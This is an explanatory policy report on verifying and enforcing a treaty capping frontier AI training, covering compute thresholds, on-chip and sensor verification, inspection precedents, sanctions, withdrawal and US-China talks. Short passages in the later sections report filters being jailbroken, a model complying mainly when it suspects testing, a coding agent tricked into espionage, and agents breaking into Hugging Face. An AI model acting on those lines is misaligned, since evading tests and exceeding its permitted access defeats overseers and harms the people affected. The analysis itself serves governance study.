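MIRI's draft requires owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so chips of any make are counted by their speed. Smaller clusters go unmonitored, which is acceptable only if they are too slow to train anything dangerous.

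Scher and colleagues assume that training is about two and a half times as fast as in the table, because developers can use less precise 8-bit numbers. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, in 7.3 days. They would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit and about 20 years to reach 10²⁵. Someone could secretly complete a small run that needed approval, but a banned run would take so long that few would try.

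A higher limit on cluster size would be easier to enforce but much less safe. A developer with a thousand chips could exceed MIRI's training limit within a month, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could find a cluster of that size. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, though they say the limit might have to drop to eight.

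These times assume that the chips are in one place or closely connected. A developer could spread 1,000 chips over 63 sites, with about 16 at each, and still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if poor connections didn't slow the training. The draft forbids combining small clusters in this way, but inspectors would have to notice it. Slow connections are becoming less of an obstacle. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that the computers in one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many weights, so this doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model that way.

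More efficient training methods also weaken the 16-chip limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the largest cluster that is safe to ignore shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues conclude that without a ban on research, any tolerable system of inspection would last only a few years. Baker and colleagues also doubt that states could indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading. They would use verification to monitor the newest systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing.

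### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, some of which nobody has built yet. The methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so not all of them would help with a 16-chip limit.

Organisations would first declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Verifiers would then check that the declarations are true, that the declared work obeys the rules, that the declared clusters run no other large jobs, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so a treaty with excellent inspections of known data centres can still fail because of a hidden one. Each layer of verification is meant to cover all four checks.

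**On-chip security** would reveal the most. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software, could force the chip to keep a signed record of which model it trained or ran, and with what data. Verifiers could compare this record with the owner's declaration. Chips already have versions of these features, but Ansari notes that they were made to protect cloud customers from one another and don't protect the chip from someone who can take it apart. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security technologies. Owners can't repair many hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

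**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. If an operator claims that a data centre is answering customers' questions when it is training a model, the traffic should not match the claim. Technicians could add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, but the most useful ones would have to intercept traffic between individual chips, so manufacturers would need to redesign the surrounding hardware. Researchers also still have to find a reliable way to tell from the traffic what the chips are doing. The taps would handle very sensitive data, so both sides would want to examine the design for hidden spying functions.

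**Analog sensors** are less intrusive because they measure only things like power use and temperature. Verifiers would use the readings to estimate how much computing a data centre had done. They would re-run parts of the declared jobs on trusted computers to check that the jobs were genuine, then subtract the computing those jobs used from the estimate. Any computing left over might be a secret training run.

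The margin of error is a problem, however. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, the owner could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times MIRI's training limit. Sensors would therefore suit a treaty with a much higher limit. Measuring power is simple, but states would have to develop tamper-resistant sensors and install many of them.

**Whistleblower programmes** need no new technology, so states could start them soon. They could reveal anything from a hidden data centre to a false test result. A programme might pay for reports, keep names secret and have verifiers meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence employees. Rules on what employees may report would limit leaks of trade secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of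 four routes to verification, along with human audits, software and hardware.

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A secret project of that size would have many people who could reveal it. But a government could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team could shrink further as AI does more of the work.

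**Interviews** might expose a violation even if nobody means to reveal it, because people who are lying may contradict each other. Verifiers would need access to staff and an agreed list of questions. The list would also protect unrelated secrets. Interviews could begin quickly, but their value depends on how well people lie. More reliable lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

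**National intelligence** is the only layer of verification that works without the other side's consent. Agencies already recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers. These methods make it the most hostile form of verification, and other states would have trouble checking the results. A country without a strong intelligence service might have to trust what the United States and China claim about each other.

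If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance of all six missing it would be 1 in 64. In practice they would not be independent. For example, a team loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also hide the violation in interviews.

### What is ready now

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they would suit different kinds of agreement. The ones best suited to a global treaty are mostly the least ready. They include chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and chips that stop working when a licence expires, all of which still need research and development. The main exception is physical inspection, which governments could start now.

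Some other tools are nearly ready but have mainly been tried on people who weren't cheating. Software that classifies computing jobs by their power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location.

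Ansari thinks the most important missing tools are at least six to eight years away, including four years for enough new chips to reach data centres. Scher and colleagues rely on the same 2024 report as Ansari, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, but are more optimistic. They expect development to take two to five years, and think technicians could then retrofit existing chips in one or two more years if governments already knew where the chips were.

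Governments can require new security features most easily as long as a few companies make all the advanced chips. That leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. The ratings are one author's assessment of public sources, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

Until then, a strict treaty would need a lot of inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, parties would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared sites and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and normally give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would also have to track new chips from the factory. The factory is often in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear sites, which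 take place under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Developers and governments have good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from frontier models. MIRI's draft would bar inspectors reviewing code and data from taking data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember a new training method.

One way round this is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that keeps a model encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. Both sides can read the program's code in advance. The program might test whether the model helps with biological weapons and then release only "pass" or "fail". MIRI notes that the same technique could confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use.

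Britain's AISI has tried confidential evaluations of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Ansari finds that current versions can't cover jobs that run on many AI chips at once, such as frontier training. They might also fail against a hostile government that holds the chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest another solution that depends less on the security of the inspected chips. The verifier would supply and guard a small cluster, so it could trust the results. The other side would control the room around the cluster, block radio signals and search everyone who left, so it would know its weights were still inside. The two sides would agree beforehand how much information could leave, perhaps only a few test results. This would require new facilities and guards from both countries, and a bribed guard could still defeat it.

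AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states don't need any of this technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with full read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of these records, so the inspections could start quickly. The commentary accepts that secrets would leak, but says that a rival government can steal them anyway through hacking, bribery or coercion.

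Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that sensors can't, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own. But an inspector who can read all the code could also leave with the company's best methods and a good idea of where its security is weak. Stealing that information without such access is slow and uncertain, and a company can make it harder. Inspections of known companies also don't reveal hidden ones. The commentary proposes finding those by comparing chipmakers' sales with declared chips, which would be harder for chips that have already passed through several owners.

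The commentary's main precedent is American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, and the New START treaty let the host cover them during the count. Checking code, by contrast, requires an inspector to read it or trust a program to do so. The nuclear inspections also depended on political goodwill. They stopped during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them.

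### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. States report how much nuclear material they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. Similar accounting would suit AI chips, since few factories make them, each chip can have a serial number, and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

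However, a chip leaves much less evidence of how it was used. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work ended. But a chip used for a banned training run looks the same afterward as one used to answer questions. Inspectors may find no evidence of the run unless a device recorded it at the time.

Nuclear inspectors have also missed secret projects. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear weapon, partly at the same site. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too.

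The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for dealing with private companies, because its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. A party can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory. The host can protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, although inspectors at a data centre couldn't do their job with the computers logged off. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for banned or restricted chemicals, which is similar to a confidential test that reports only a pass or a fail.

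States have apparently never used challenge inspections, although they have often accused one another of breaking the convention. A government may worry that inspectors will find nothing, or that the other side will demand an inspection in return. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it. MIRI's draft would instead require its own council to approve each inspection. That council would start with only the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres.

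## How would the rules be updated, enforced and ended?

Governments began negotiating a convention to protect the ozone layer in January 1982 and adopted it on 22 March 1985. It entered into force on 22 September 1988 but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol set those limits and took effect in January 1989, seven years after the talks began.

AI changes a lot in much less time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 22-fold between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Grok-3, released in February 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a treaty took as long as the ozone convention to get from adoption to entry into force, its compute limit would be about 47 times too high when it took effect.

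Governments can move faster after a shock. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. But it mostly covered information sharing, and only three governments had to accept it before it took effect. Limits on weapons take longer. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's agreement that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years. The treaty then took three more years to enter into force.

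### Changing a limit without ratifying it again

Changing a treaty through an amendment that each state has to ratify is slow. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted one in Kigali on 15 October 2016 to cover a further group of chemicals. It took effect for Canada on 1 January 2019, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019). The United States ratified it only in October 2022.

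For chemicals the protocol already covers, the parties can use a quicker procedure called an adjustment. Under the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, they must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

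The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of controlled chemicals in an annex. When the executive council recommends a technical change, the change goes through unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the conference of all parties decides, and more than a third of those voting can block the change. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified. In October 2018, after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, three governments proposed adding Novichok agents to the lists. The conference adopted the proposal in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after it was proposed.

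Shipping conventions rely on tacit acceptance, which means silence counts as consent. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, an IMO committee can adopt a technical change by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect at least 18 months later, unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. Governments introduced the rule in 1974 because too few states had accepted any of the six sets of changes adopted for the previous convention.

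A state that objects to an amendment under SOLAS is not bound by it, even if every other state is. That would be acceptable for the format of an incident report but dangerous for a training limit, because developers could move to the state that objected. The Montreal procedure therefore suits limits better.

The voting rule would determine who could block a change. An earlier version of the Montreal Protocol's rule, also published by UNEP, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI treaty similarly weighted votes by computing capacity, the United States, with about 75% of the world's capacity, could block any change alone. If each state had one vote, states without frontier developers could tighten limits that mainly affected American and Chinese companies.

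An adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect. By then a compute limit may be three times too high, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The parties could agree in advance that the limit falls by two-thirds each year unless they vote to stop it, but progress isn't that regular. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

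To deal with such jumps, MIRI would let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from an executive council on which the United States and China each have a veto. Under Article III of the version written for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of 15 states would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority. This would be far quicker than the older procedures, but Washington and Beijing would probably not accept a council that could outvote them both.

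Even a binding change may not affect companies immediately. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide was not law that American courts could enforce. Each party's licensing statute would therefore have to set out how the regulator adopts new figures, and some parliaments would object to being bound by a limit they never voted on.

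### From a question to sanctions

A suspected breach may be a misunderstanding, so enforcement usually begins with a request for an explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party ten days to answer, while MIRI's agreement gives it 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to explain. In five days, 100,000 chips running at the speed assumed earlier perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times MIRI's training limit. The developer should therefore have to pause the suspected run while its government prepares an answer, although a rival could then interrupt a lawful run by asking about it.

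Some governments break rules because they can't afford to keep them. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other parties supported international funding to help it stop, but restricted its exports, and Russia ended production in 2000. Similar help would make sense for a state that has passed an AI law but has nobody who can test a model.

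If the problem continues, other governments could suspend their recognition of the state's approvals. They could begin with new models, to give hospitals and other users time to replace the systems they already rely on. Suspension would be a strong penalty for a country that exports AI but would hardly affect a secret government project with no customers.

Trade measures, such as cutting off chips, could slow a project of that kind, but the target would still have the chips it already owned. Discussing states outside its agreement, MIRI suggests that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective without worldwide membership. Under the agreement, the council could also order a violator to give up hardware, though the United States or China could apparently veto an order against itself.

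The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a harsher response. If one party's serious breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own obligations. In an AI treaty, such a breach of the training limits by one country would let the others suspend those limits too. The threat might deter a breach, but carrying it out would restart the AI race.

International organisations tend to punish violations slowly. Syria's air force used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017, but the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

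The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force. But the United States and China, the leading AI powers, are permanent members and can veto either measure, so a referral would be of little use against them.

### Force as a last resort

MIRI's agreement would let a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. The party could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy AI hardware in a military attack. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

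Under the draft, the attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and would have to reduce harm to civilians where practical. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. The executive council would review each attack, but the draft doesn't require the attacker to get the council's approval first.

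Bombing a data centre could start a war. A state outside the agreement has not promised not to retaliate, and a party that has promised might still retaliate if attacked. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but Iran still fired missiles in response to the 2025 strikes. The United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons.

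MIRI's position also conflicts with international law. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend it to a training run. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter. A new treaty can't exempt states from this rule, because the Charter prevails over their other agreements.

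A mistake is also more likely than with a nuclear plant, because a data centre training a banned model looks much like one serving customers. A government that feared an attack might put its data centres underground or rush to finish training before anyone could strike.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are "escalatory". They argue that governments that understood the danger would be willing to use force anyway, and that clear rules would deter violations and make abuse harder. This is a reasonable argument for stating in advance what would provoke an attack, but a weaker one for letting one government decide alone that the evidence justifies one.

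### Leaving the treaty

Arms-control treaties commonly let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party largely judges this for itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required six months. The United States left it in 2002 and President Bush explained that it hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles (quoted in Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

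North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal. Russia avoided the notice period for New START in 2023 by suspending its participation instead of withdrawing. Omitting the exit clause wouldn't necessarily keep states in, because the Vienna Convention sometimes allows a party to leave if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this would most likely happen if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties.

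A legal notice period gives little protection if the departing state keeps its data centres. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed MIRI's training limit seven hours after leaving and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. It could prepare the code and data during the notice period, or ignore the notice period. The other parties would have a few weeks to decide whether to resume training. Some might resume at once for fear of falling behind, even if the departing state had not started training.

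MIRI's draft therefore requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. A government that left because it wanted to train a frontier model would have little reason to comply.

Scher and colleagues accept that a state that broke the treaty could move quickly while AI chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. They suggest intermediate options, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several states renew the chips' licences. Both would also let a rival shut down ordinary services.

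Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal so that, if a state outside the treaty started building a large data centre, the parties could leave before it caught up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A longer notice period protects the remaining parties from the one that leaves, but it also makes it harder for all of them to respond to an outsider. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

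### When to lift the limits

The parties might also want to relax the limits if AI became safer. Finke looked for precedents in arms control (START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and two treaties on nuclear weapons) and in the ozone and Paris climate agreements. None specifies what the parties must achieve before the whole treaty ends. They mainly deal with states that want to leave earlier.

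Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute but can't switch off one another's chips. Finke judges conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, given here from most to least important. A condition should be accurate, so that states meet it only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they don't prefer to break the treaty. The parties should be able to verify that they have met it. It also helps if a similar condition has worked before.

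The table gives Finke's ratings of the candidate conditions. They are one author's judgements rather than measurements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No accidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One shared global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
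| An end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness means both safer AI and a society better able to cope with it. An expert council could judge whether the parties had made enough progress, but a government might not want outside experts to decide when its companies could resume work. A specific test would be easier to check, such as requiring any model above a certain level of ability to resist every attempt to make it give harmful answers.

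Tests of that kind can be misleading, as Finke shows with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop a model helping with dangerous requests. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people got round the filters in every case within five days. Under a treaty, the first result might have led the parties to raise the limit.

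The absence of accidents is weak evidence too, because AI trained under a cap might be safe even if more powerful AI would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an accident. A global project would end some of the competition between companies, but it would need unusual cooperation and still have to decide when its own work was safe.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

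A temporary treaty gives researchers time to learn, but it also favors any government that wants the limits to end. If the treaty expires without a new agreement, that government can reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests that the consent of only some parties might be enough, which would help if they included both the United States and China.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has the opposite problem. They suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as several years of success in safety research and an established consensus that the methods work, but the treaty has no end date. The United States and China must both approve any change to its main text, so either could keep the limits in place long after the other thought them unnecessary. The parties would have to decide at the start whether the limits should continue or lapse if they later disagree, and that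 choice may matter more than the wording of the conditions.

### Agents that follow the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that follow their instructions except when doing so would break a chosen treaty. Developers would extend the techniques they already use to make models follow written principles, with the treaty as the text to follow. A government could then show that its agents would comply, and inspectors would not need to watch everything the agents did.

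This could work for a simple rule, such as a ban on attacking a list of hospitals and power stations. The developer could update the list in every agent as soon as the parties changed it. Words like "necessary and proportionate" would be harder, because American and Chinese agents might interpret them differently. *Treaty-Following AI* considers applying the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or setting up a special body to settle disputes. It also proposes holding states legally responsible for what their agents do, so that a government couldn't simply blame the software.

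Training an AI agent on a treaty doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI marketed as trained partly on the laws of war, but other governments can learn little from that claim about how the model behaves. A model may also comply mainly when it suspects it is being tested. And an agent can only refuse what it recognises as a breach. In 2025, a group got Anthropic's coding agent to help with spying by pretending the work was defensive.

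The other parties would still have to check that a government was using the approved agent. That is as hard as checking which model a data centre is running, and a government could keep a second agent without the restriction for secret work. The proposal also does not cover agents that private companies deploy, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It would not stop human engineers from training a banned model either.

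For now, treaty-following AI agents would be most useful as an extra safeguard in governments that already intend to comply. Even those governments may hesitate to give their armed forces an agent that can refuse an order in a crisis, especially if they can't tell whether the other side's agents would refuse too.

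## Would the United States and China join, and what could others do without them?

How much restraint a government will accept depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, helps show when a treaty could change the outcome.

### Restrain or race

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between restraint (keeping to agreed limits) and racing ahead. The table gives invented values for the four outcomes, with the American value first. Higher numbers are better.

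| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version, both governments like joint restraint best, and it is worth 3 to each. Racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner also has to live with a dangerous technology. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that restrains alone gets nothing. If the United States thinks China will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only if *q* is above one half. Two governments that both want restraint may still race because neither trusts the other.

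Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, because a lead would bring lasting military dominance. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Martin and Kelly's argument that mutual restraint is rational for both countries fits the first version much better than this one.

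Inspections change both versions. Suppose they detect a secret race with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that both get 1. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 4*p* on average instead of 5. If the other state is certain to restrain itself, cheating is worth less than restraint once *p* is above one half. The next table shows how confident each state must be that the other will restrain itself before restraint is the better choice.

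| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If racing alone is worth 2 | If racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% |

With good inspections the two columns are almost the same, so governments that disagree about how much a lead is worth could still sign the same treaty. Penalties also make cheating easier to deter. If sanctions cut the payoff for getting caught from 1 to 0, the detection rate needed falls from 50% to 40%, again assuming the other side shows restraint.

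These results depend on detecting cheating in time, which is difficult when a large cluster can finish a frontier training run within a month. They also assume that a government prefers joint restraint to a race. If the United States expects to win and values a race at 4, it will race even if inspections are perfect. China might worry that a freeze would make America's lead permanent, and so value joint restraint less.

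### Washington

President Trump's public position is closest to that of a government that prefers to race. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI in general.) He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and people had to be careful.

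The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it isn't legally enforceable, and each company still decides what to train and release. It could still help a later treaty, because foreign inspectors would want many of the records that an auditor needs.

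A president who wanted a treaty would still have to get it through the Senate. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve, so 34 can block it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. Two years later it rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty, with 48 senators in favour. An AI treaty would need substantial support from both parties, and one large industry could probably find 34 senators who shared its objections.

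Presidents sometimes avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Other governments would hesitate to stop their own AI projects in return for a promise that might last only four years. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it does with trade deals. That might suit an AI treaty, because Congress would have to pass a licensing law anyway.

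Ratification is less of an obstacle in China, where the standing committee of the national legislature decides and the Communist Party controls the outcome. Still, China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has not ratified it.

### What the two governments have agreed

Beijing confirmed in May 2026, after Trump's state visit, that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with Washington, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in New York led by vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese report on a commerce ministry briefing.

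Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that follow-up work will continue under the same trade mechanism. AI therefore shares an agenda with tariffs and investment. This could help negotiators strike a broader bargain, but a quarrel over chips or farm exports could also interrupt safety talks.

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on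 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement on a different subject, military AI. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays an account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That account is compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer.

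This goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons because it also covers conventional operations. But neither side can check it, and "involved" could mean little more than pressing a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in VOA's report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding also doesn't limit which models either country may train.

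The United States and China continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

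Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks both sides may prefer easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust. The incident channel could also build trust if each government uses it to report an embarrassing accident before the other finds out.

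### What China has proposed

China has been more willing than the United States to talk about a global institution. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported both UN discussions about creating one and risk-based testing of AI systems. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

Both proposals emphasise access to AI. The 2023 initiative gives every country an equal right to develop AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, a fairly clear reference to American chip controls. Neither proposal would cap training compute or set a test that a frontier model must pass, so China hasn't said which of its own models it would give up.

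These proposals suggest that, in return for joining, China might want chips and a body in which the United States has no special control. The United States would find both hard to accept. By selling the chips, it would give a rival the hardware needed to break the treaty, and it would have to rely on inspectors to detect any violation. China would have to admit those inspectors to its data centres, including some that it may use for military work.

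### Twenty countries and the European Commission

The clearest sign of support for an international body came from smaller countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had 22 signatories when it appeared on 21 September. Two are Finnish, one is the president of the European Commission, and the others represent Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. That makes 20 countries, not the 22 reported in InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek news report.

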